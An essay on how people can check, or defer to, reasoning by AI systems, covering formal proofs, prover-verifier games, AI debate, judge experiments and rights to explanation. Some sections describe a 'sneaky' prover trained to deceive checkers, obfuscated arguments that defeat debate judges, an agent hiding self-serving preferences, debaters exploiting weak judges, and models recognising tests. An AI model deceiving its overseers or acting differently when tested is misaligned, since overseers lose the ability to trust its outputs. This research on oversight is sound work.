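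Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Navier–Stokes code does contain a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems sound. But the Lean check does not cover the paper, which explains to human readers why the theorem is true. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method still has to check its steps in the usual way.

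Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into code, because the prose can be ambiguous. This result is about the worst case, though, and mathematicians who compare one paper with one Lean file can often resolve the ambiguities.

A dispute over another OpenAI result concerns what the theorem means. In October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof, whose Lean code is now public, establishes only "weak existence", which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Lean's kernel cannot settle that objection, because someone has to read both the code and the official description and understand what they mean.

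### What mathematicians want once a result is certain

On the day it announced the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI also published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. The hypothesis held that there is some number c above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT with n choices needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of steps is 2 to the power

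K × n × (log log n) / √(log n)

where K is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so whatever c is, this power eventually falls below c × n. It shrinks very slowly, and only roughly halves between a million choices and 10¹⁰⁰. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted new proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, so the new proofs were hardly needed to establish that. He recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result.

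Understanding matters here because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems do not become easy just because the hypothesis is false, so someone has to understand the new method well enough to work out which of them it applies to. Fortnow notes, for example, that it brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because turning that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

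Fortnow learned as a student that checking a proof is different from understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof in 1985 until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," he writes. He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

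The mathematician Terence Tao has compared AI proofs to a helicopter ride that takes people straight to their destination, so they miss what they would have learned about the country by walking. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) treats this as a trade-off between truth and informativeness.

Park makes the point more strongly, calling a proof "a product" and understanding "a capacity." His main example is the disproof that the two teams tried to put into Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and translated it into terms their colleagues could use. Park argues that the proof became knowledge others could build on only because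 people had the training to understand it.

Park is campaigning for public funding of mathematics, and an opponent could reply that AI systems might soon take in new proofs as well as produce them. Fortnow already suggests that readers who get stuck in a proof ask an AI for help. If AI systems become better than people at simplifying and extending proofs, mathematics could keep producing theorems without people understanding them. Many mathematicians would say that understanding was the point of the subject, and people would still need enough of it to decide whether a formal statement captures the question they meant to ask.

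STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require authors to explain every paper submitted for 2027 in a video, which the call for papers sets at 20 to 30 minutes. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it, and such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. All listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission. The two previous meetings drew about 800 papers each, and the public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

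The committee will still judge the paper, not the video, and an author could presumably read from a script written by an AI. But the rule is an explainability requirement in a field where computers can check correctness. A person who can defend the result must explain why it is right, and this would apply even to a theorem that Lean had verified.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

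Few decisions outside mathematics come with a formal proof. Park wants AI systems to put the most important claims behind a decision into a form that machines can check, but he concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or the wrong objective. For the grid, Lean could confirm that no line carries more than its limit if demand follows the forecast, but not that the forecast is correct.

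Researchers have therefore tried to train models to write ordinary prose that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made an early attempt in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a larger one called the prover and a smaller one called the verifier. The training repeats three steps.

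1. The verifier studies a balanced mixture of solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds. It learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives new problems, along with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It writes a solution to each, and the verifier scores how convincing it is.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

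In the mathematical version of the game, fulfilling the role always matters more than being convincing. If v is the verifier's score, and q is 1 when the solution fits the role and 0 when it does not, the reward r satisfies

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

and among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more. The helpful prover therefore gains nothing by making a wrong answer persuasive. The verifier also keeps meeting the best deceptions the sneaky prover can produce, a protection that the raters in ordinary training on human feedback do not have.

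The ideal outcome has two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first has a stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable, but real models only partly achieve them.

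The researchers then asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. Training a prover only for correct answers had made its solutions harder for people to evaluate. Over the rounds of the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the verifier was only a small model. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. The training that makes the helpful prover's solutions easier to check therefore also produces a model skilled at deceiving people, which a company would have to keep out of use.

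The helpful prover solved more problems than the model had before training, but fewer than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They call a solution "legible" if a reader would spot any errors in it, so the word means something closer to "checkable" than to "readable". They distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reasoned, and consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high.

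School arithmetic was a convenient test because the researchers already had the answers, which they needed to train the verifier and reward the prover. Nobody has a set of fifteen-year grid plans marked right or wrong, so the engineers could train a verifier only on smaller questions and hope that its skill carried over to full plans.

People also make mistakes when checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person who questions a model as a fallible verifier. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a check passes half of all false claims, and a person gets the result backwards 2% of the time. If a claim must pass ten independent checks, a false one will pass them all at most 0.52¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.14%. But a true claim that should pass every check will fail at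 least one about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). These figures don't hold if the checks share a source of error, such as the same demand forecast.

### Debate between AI systems

A person may recognise a flaw in an argument when someone else points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using this in a scheme called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides between them. Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

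Suppose one system defends a plan to close the power station and another attacks it. The attacker might point out that the plan relies on January imports from a neighbouring country that runs short that month. The engineers can check January's figures without working through the rest of the plan. If the defender disputes the point, it has to break its argument into smaller steps, and the attacker picks the step it thinks is wrong. If each round divides the disputed part into ten, six rounds would narrow an argument of a million steps to a single step that the judge can examine.

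This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. Suppose a debater argues that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent has run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal the factors. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. If it challenges a claim at random, it will probably choose a true one and lose.

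Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either. In this case a judge could run the quick test too, but a judge of the grid plan has no such test. That judge just hears one system give a detailed argument and another say there must be a mistake somewhere.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a form of debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its argument into steps. The estimator gives each step a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a step and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step in the same way.

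For the thousand ranges, the estimator can give every statement a 99.9% chance of being true. A thousand chances of 0.1% add up to one expected false statement, which is consistent with its view that the number is not prime. To beat it, the prover would need better information than the estimator about some particular range. If the prover cannot tell where the factor is either, it cannot show that any estimate is wrong. The honest estimator can therefore win without doing much more computation than the prover.

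However, a dishonest estimator could raise the same tiny doubts about a correct argument with a thousand necessary steps. The prover would have to show that a step deserved 100% rather than 99.9%, which it may be unable to do. The guarantee therefore assumes that arguments for true answers are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. An argument for closing the power station might be stable if several separate lines of evidence supported it, but not if it relied on a long series of steps that all had to be correct.

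### How well judges do

In early experiments, people judged short debates about a story they had not read in full, and the debates did not make them more accurate. Later studies found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but gave no consistent advantage otherwise, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

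Their own experiments, with 507 people, did not use hidden texts. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In a comparison called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI system that argued for one answer, right or wrong. The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges. The table shows how often judges picked the correct statement out of two.

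| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people after a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging but modest. The people who saw a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so part of their gain only brought them up to that level. They finished less than eight points above it. Among the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance, but Gemma's was too large for that.

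In the earlier example, the grid's engineers lose twenty times as much from a wrong proposal as they gain from a right one, and they needed to accept right proposals at least 2.2 times as often as wrong ones. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on both kinds accepts them in a ratio of 57.6 to 42.4, or about 1.4. Weighted voting gives about 1.9, still below 2.2. But when Carro and colleagues kept only the 27.6% of judgments made with the highest confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, a ratio of 3. Engineers who acted only when a debate left them very confident might therefore gain more than they lose, if the same rates held for power grids, though they would leave most proposals undecided.

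Checking answers this way will probably get harder as systems get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Training can also help or hurt. Carro and colleagues mention one experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge, and another in which training through debate reduced cheating.

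Some researchers doubt that the systems should compete at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, because a contest in persuasion is too hard for the judge to assess. This would help with an honest disagreement about January's imports, but it seems less suited to an agent hiding a preference for its own data centres, since the agent would have to help find the point that exposes it.

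### When the reader is another AI system

In much of this work, the first reader of an explanation is an AI system. Kirchner's prover wrote for a small model, and companies have reason to prefer AI judges because they are faster and cheaper than people. Whether an explanation written for an AI still meets the original demand for explainability depends on who made that demand and why.

The Court of Justice held that CK herself had a right to an explanation she could understand, so one that only another model could follow would not be enough, however accurate it was. A chatbot's plain-language version would help her only if it was still faithful. Under the AI Act, people are likewise expected to understand a high-risk system's limits and interpret its output. A second AI system can help them do this, but they remain responsible for it.

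If we only need to know whether an answer is right, a machine may be better than a person at checking it. Nobody thinks less of the Riemann proof because a program checked it. But Schliesser warns that machines built to check AI would also be opaque and need checks of their own. He compares them to a bureaucracy, in which a ruler who cannot watch the whole population appoints officials and then has to monitor them too.

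The warning applies to a language model that judges a debate, but much less to Lean. Lean's kernel works by fixed rules, and programmers can read it and write their own version, so the chain of checkers ends at something people can inspect. A language model's verdict comes from billions of weights that nobody can read, and the model may share blind spots with the system it judges.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of three AI judges discussed a debate before deciding. When all three were copies of the same model, outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. When the judges came from different model families, outvoted judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and switched to it 25.8% of the time. Engineers who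 want AI systems to review the grid plan should therefore use models from several developers rather than several copies of the agent.

Even a good panel would leave the workers at the closed power station without an answer. If the official tells them only that three AI systems found the agent's argument convincing, they cannot dispute the argument. A single point from the debate, such as the claim about January's imports, would be more useful to them because they could look up the figures and argue about them.

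## Relying on a good record instead of reasons

The official could also tell the workers that the agent's advice about power stations has nearly always turned out well. That would give them some grounds for accepting the closure without an explanation. Accepting a source's answer because the source is reliable, without judging its reasons, is called deference. Patients defer to doctors and passengers to pilots, and a system that reasons better than any person seems an even better candidate for deference.

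### Reliability without an explanation

Medicine offers perhaps the strongest case for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies moods. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Clinical trials later showed the theory was wrong.

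*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts a 2019 argument about AI by the philosopher Alex John London. London argued that when people understand the underlying causes poorly, hospitals should not choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Patients would suffer missed diagnoses and needless tests as a result.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a general theory they call computational reliabilism. It builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine: a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that researchers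 are justified in believing a result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

Researchers also need grounds for calling a program reliable. Durán and Formanek list four, and a history of successes and failures is only one of them. Another is to test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. Researchers can also check whether several different models agree, which makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one of them. The last is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself. All these methods can be faulty, so researchers need reasons to trust them too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

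Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. Even on this theory, high accuracy alone does not justify relying on an algorithm. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) discusses a neural network that supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. That accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and nothing connected those traits to what researchers know about the causes of crime.

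### What a record can support

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 1,000 dosing decisions, picked at random from its ordinary cases, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding no errors would be only about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, even if nobody there understands a single recommendation.

Relying on a good record works only for cases like the ones in the test. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software had to store a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big because Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Face-recognition programs with good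 records also did worse when people wore surgical masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A partial explanation can help here. Anyone who knows that a program measures the curve of the mouth can predict that masks will cause errors, but someone who knows only its success rate can't tell which changes matter. The grid's engineers would have this problem because much of what happens over fifteen years will be new.

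A good record can also hide rare disasters. If a dosing system makes a lethal error once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. The hospital would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Durán takes up an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop trusting an algorithm, even if its success rate hardly changes.

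Durán replies that the answer depends on what caused the error. If the same error appears when engineers run the program again independently, the fault is probably systematic, and they should check whether the evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck. This advice is reasonable for a misidentified photograph but less reassuring for a rocket or a national power grid, where the first serious error may be the disaster that testing was supposed to prevent.

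A system may also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have made the cars look better. AI systems could do this without any engineer planning it, and Claude Opus 4.6 already seems to recognise many of its tests. A system that recognises a test may not cheat on it, but the results become weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Results from ordinary use are better evidence if someone checks them and the system cannot tell which ones will be checked.

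A record consists of answers that someone has checked, so at the most severe degree of superhuman reasoning there may be no record. The engineers could count how often the agent correctly forecast next week's demand. But to trust its fifteen-year plan on that basis, they would have to assume that its skill at these short-term forecasts carries over to a plan they cannot check.

### Whether people set machines a stricter standard

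Most people defer to human experts without knowing what goes on in their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard that no judge or loan officer could meet. A loan officer may form an impression from an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds, then sincerely cite her finances as the reason for the decision. Yet in 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that AI systems with a substantial impact on someone's life must be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying the use of neural networks for some purposes.

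Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but want explanations like those people give each other. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house. A description of her brain states would be useless to them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an explanation of an algorithm's decision should likewise give a few important reasons and leave out the algorithm's internal workings.

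The criticism applies to anyone who wants every weight in a network explained, but not to the ruling in CK's case, which required a concise explanation she could understand.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is less dangerous than AI's. The hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly and are much alike from person to person, so people have a fair idea of what others might do. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. A plausible reason that an AI gives afterwards may therefore hide a process unlike any human one. In one harmless example, the Claude model that described carrying the 1 had not done the sum that way, although a schoolchild who gave the same account very probably would have.

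Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly as people do and had behaved predictably for a long time. So a long record could justify treating machines and people alike, but a model that its developer replaces after a few months will never have one.

### Two ways to defer

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what people should do with their own reasons once they have found an AI system more reliable than they are. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the system's verdict should replace those reasons. He prefers a "total evidence" view, in which people treat the verdict as one reason, usually a weighty one, and combine it with their own.

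The argument for replacement is that someone who always overrules a more accurate system gains nothing from its accuracy. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an AI system is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times, and the system will be right in about 19 of those. A doctor who went with her own opinion each time they disagreed would still be right only 80% of the time.

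But a doctor who weighs all the evidence would also side with the system in those 23 cases. She would be less sure, because the system is right in 95% of cases overall but only 83% of disagreements. The two views lead to different actions only when a person has strong evidence that the system lacks.

Durán describes a real case of this kind, in which NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' prescription records, flagged a woman as a drug misuser because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 95% of the patients such a program flags really do misuse painkillers. A doctor sees a flagged patient and knows that most of the prescriptions in her file were for her dog.

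Of 2,000 flagged patients, 1,900 misuse painkillers and 100 do not. Suppose pet prescriptions fill the files of 19 of the misusers (1%) and 50 of the others (half). Then only 19 of the 69 flagged patients with files like the woman's, or about 28%, are misusers. On the replacement view, the doctor should set aside what she knows about the dog, believe the flag and refuse the painkillers. On the total evidence view, the doctor should conclude that the woman is probably telling the truth and treat her pain.

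A defender of replacement could say that the doctor should correct the file and ask the program again. Lange also recommends this where possible. Correcting the file will not help if the program cannot distinguish a dog's prescription from its owner's.

Lange's own rule is to defer by default but to hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
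- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these would matter even with superhuman reasoning, because a weaker reasoner can know a fact that a stronger one has never received. It is also the hardest to apply. Lange warns that people who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns their listeners, but many AI systems give no such signs.

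Following the rule also takes judgment that people often lack. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system that was 86% accurate. They scored 55.5% without its help and 53.9% with it, because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort. An AI system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate people's decisions will be when they use it.

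*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disputes whether AI systems deserve deference as authorities. It argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack, so people have no obligation to rely on a system just because its predictions are accurate. It also argues that a person who has mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

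Much of this disagreement is about the word "authority". Lange's definition requires only that an authority be better placed to reach the truth and able to help others reach it. A patient who wants the right dose has reason to care about the system's error rate whether or not the system understands medicine. The hybrid is attractive when the person can catch the system's mistakes. It is less clear what an official would contribute if she could follow neither the system's reasoning nor its answers.

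### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove what looks like a severe limit on deference. No AI system, they show, can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** every answer the system gives is correct, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trust:** the people in some group all assume that the system is accurate.
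- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts a trick that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to find limits on proof and computation. Let A be a system that judges whether computer programs always finish or can run forever. In the simplest version, A always replies, and gives the same reply to the same question. Someone then writes a program G that does the following.

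1. G asks A, "Does G always finish?"
2. If A replies "yes", G runs forever.
3. If A replies anything else, including "don't know", G stops.

If A said "yes", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never says it. G must therefore reach the third step and stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always finishes, but A cannot say so without making it false. "No" would be false too, so A has to say "don't know" to a question that people who trust it can answer.

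Upgrading A to handle G does not help, because someone can write a new program that consults the upgraded system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning problems and for systems that give probabilities. Even if a system's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones, the system must decline to answer for some program that finishes at least 99% of the time.

The theorem is correct but has little bearing on whether a hospital should rely on its dosing system. People have the same blind spot. If someone asks Anna, "Will you avoid saying 'yes' to this question?", she cannot truthfully say yes. Her friends, who know she never lies, can work out that the right answer is yes. They reason no better than Anna, but the question is not about them. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than AI in general.

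The definitions are also much stricter than ordinary usage. A system fails to reach "human-level reasoning" if it misses a single problem that a person can solve, so one that had proved the Riemann hypothesis could still fall short because of G. The human proof that G finishes also depends on the assumption that A never makes mistakes, which people don't assume when they rely on a doctor or a chess program.

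Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case, but they think general-purpose systems might one day meet such self-referential problems in practice. For example, an attacker could plausibly write a program that runs an AI safety checker on itself and does damage only if the checker approves it. They prove a version of the theorem for harmful behaviour, which implies that even a perfect checker must decline to approve some programs that would do no harm.

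### What institutions owe people

So far, the question has been whether deference leads to right answers. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) that people can also have a moral claim to reasons, separate from the legal right that CK won. She bases this claim on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know an institution's rules to plan around them and present their case. They also need to know how the institution applied those rules so they can challenge mistakes and unfairness.

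The interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to avoid, such as courts and benefits offices. Vredenburgh concludes that people there have a right to explanations based on rules. Some of these explanations justify a decision and others describe what caused it. She thinks institutions can provide this protection without too great a burden. *No right to an explanation* argues instead that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation.

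Buijsman accepts that people have a claim to reasons but thinks institutions can honour it and still use opaque AI. Institutions must be able to explain the decision, and they can if the AI system does not make it. One AI system used in hospitals suggests which tests would settle whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors then make the diagnosis from the results. At a health insurer, an AI system pays the claims that it scores highly. Employees decide the rest without its help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can ask a person why.

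A benefits office could copy the insurer if it had an AI adviser better than any official. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims, of which 600 are valid. The adviser judges 95% of valid claims and 95% of invalid ones correctly, while officials judge 80% of each correctly. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of the officials' mistakes, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Refusals that an official can explain |
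|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 120 | 80 | All 440 |
| The AI adviser alone | 30 | 20 | None of 410 |
| The adviser pays the claims it accepts, and officials decide the rest | 6 | 96 | All 310 |

Compared with letting the adviser decide everything, the insurer's arrangement wrongly refuses 24 fewer people and pays 76 more invalid claims. If a wrongful refusal is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the arrangement provides reasons and also gives better results. Another merit is that officials can overrule the adviser only in the claimant's favour.

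The real results would probably be worse than these figures suggest. Officials may also struggle to recognize the valid claims that the adviser misses. They would soon notice that about 93% of the files they reviewed were invalid, and might start refusing them without much thought. Their reasons would also be incomplete. If the adviser sent an unusually large share of one group's valid claims to officials, that group would suffer more wrongful refusals, and no explanation of a single refusal would show it.

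The table also shows what Vredenburgh's right could cost applicants. If the office let officials decide every case in order to provide explanations, it would wrongly refuse 90 more people than the adviser would. Those people could reasonably say they would rather have had the money than the reasons. The cost of providing explanations is much easier to defend as tolerable when the office bears it in extra payments.

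Vredenburgh's argument may leave more room for the adviser than this suggests. Suppose a published rule grants a benefit to anyone who cannot walk 200 metres, and the adviser only estimates how far a claimant can walk. The office can tell the claimant the rule and the estimate, and she can challenge the estimate with a doctor's report or by showing how far she can walk. The adviser's record might be reason enough to rely on its estimate, as it is with a blood test. If the adviser instead found its own pattern for who deserves support, and nobody could state it, the claimant would have no rule to plan around or argue about, however good the pattern was.

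It would also be hard to know that the adviser was better. People can measure a walk, but whether someone deserves support is partly a matter of judgment. If the office marked the adviser's answers against those of its officials, it would count every case in which the adviser gave a better answer than they did as an error.

The insurer's arrangement would be harder to use in court, because it relies on a welcome outcome that nobody needs explained, and in a civil case one side always loses. A court would have to use its adviser more like the sepsis system, having it find precedents, point out gaps in the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. The judge would then decide and give her own reasons.

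This keeps much of the benefit when the adviser finds an argument that the judge can follow but could not have found herself. When its advice depends on something no judge can follow, she must either ignore advice that is probably right or follow it and write a judgment whose stated reasons are not the ones that decided the case.
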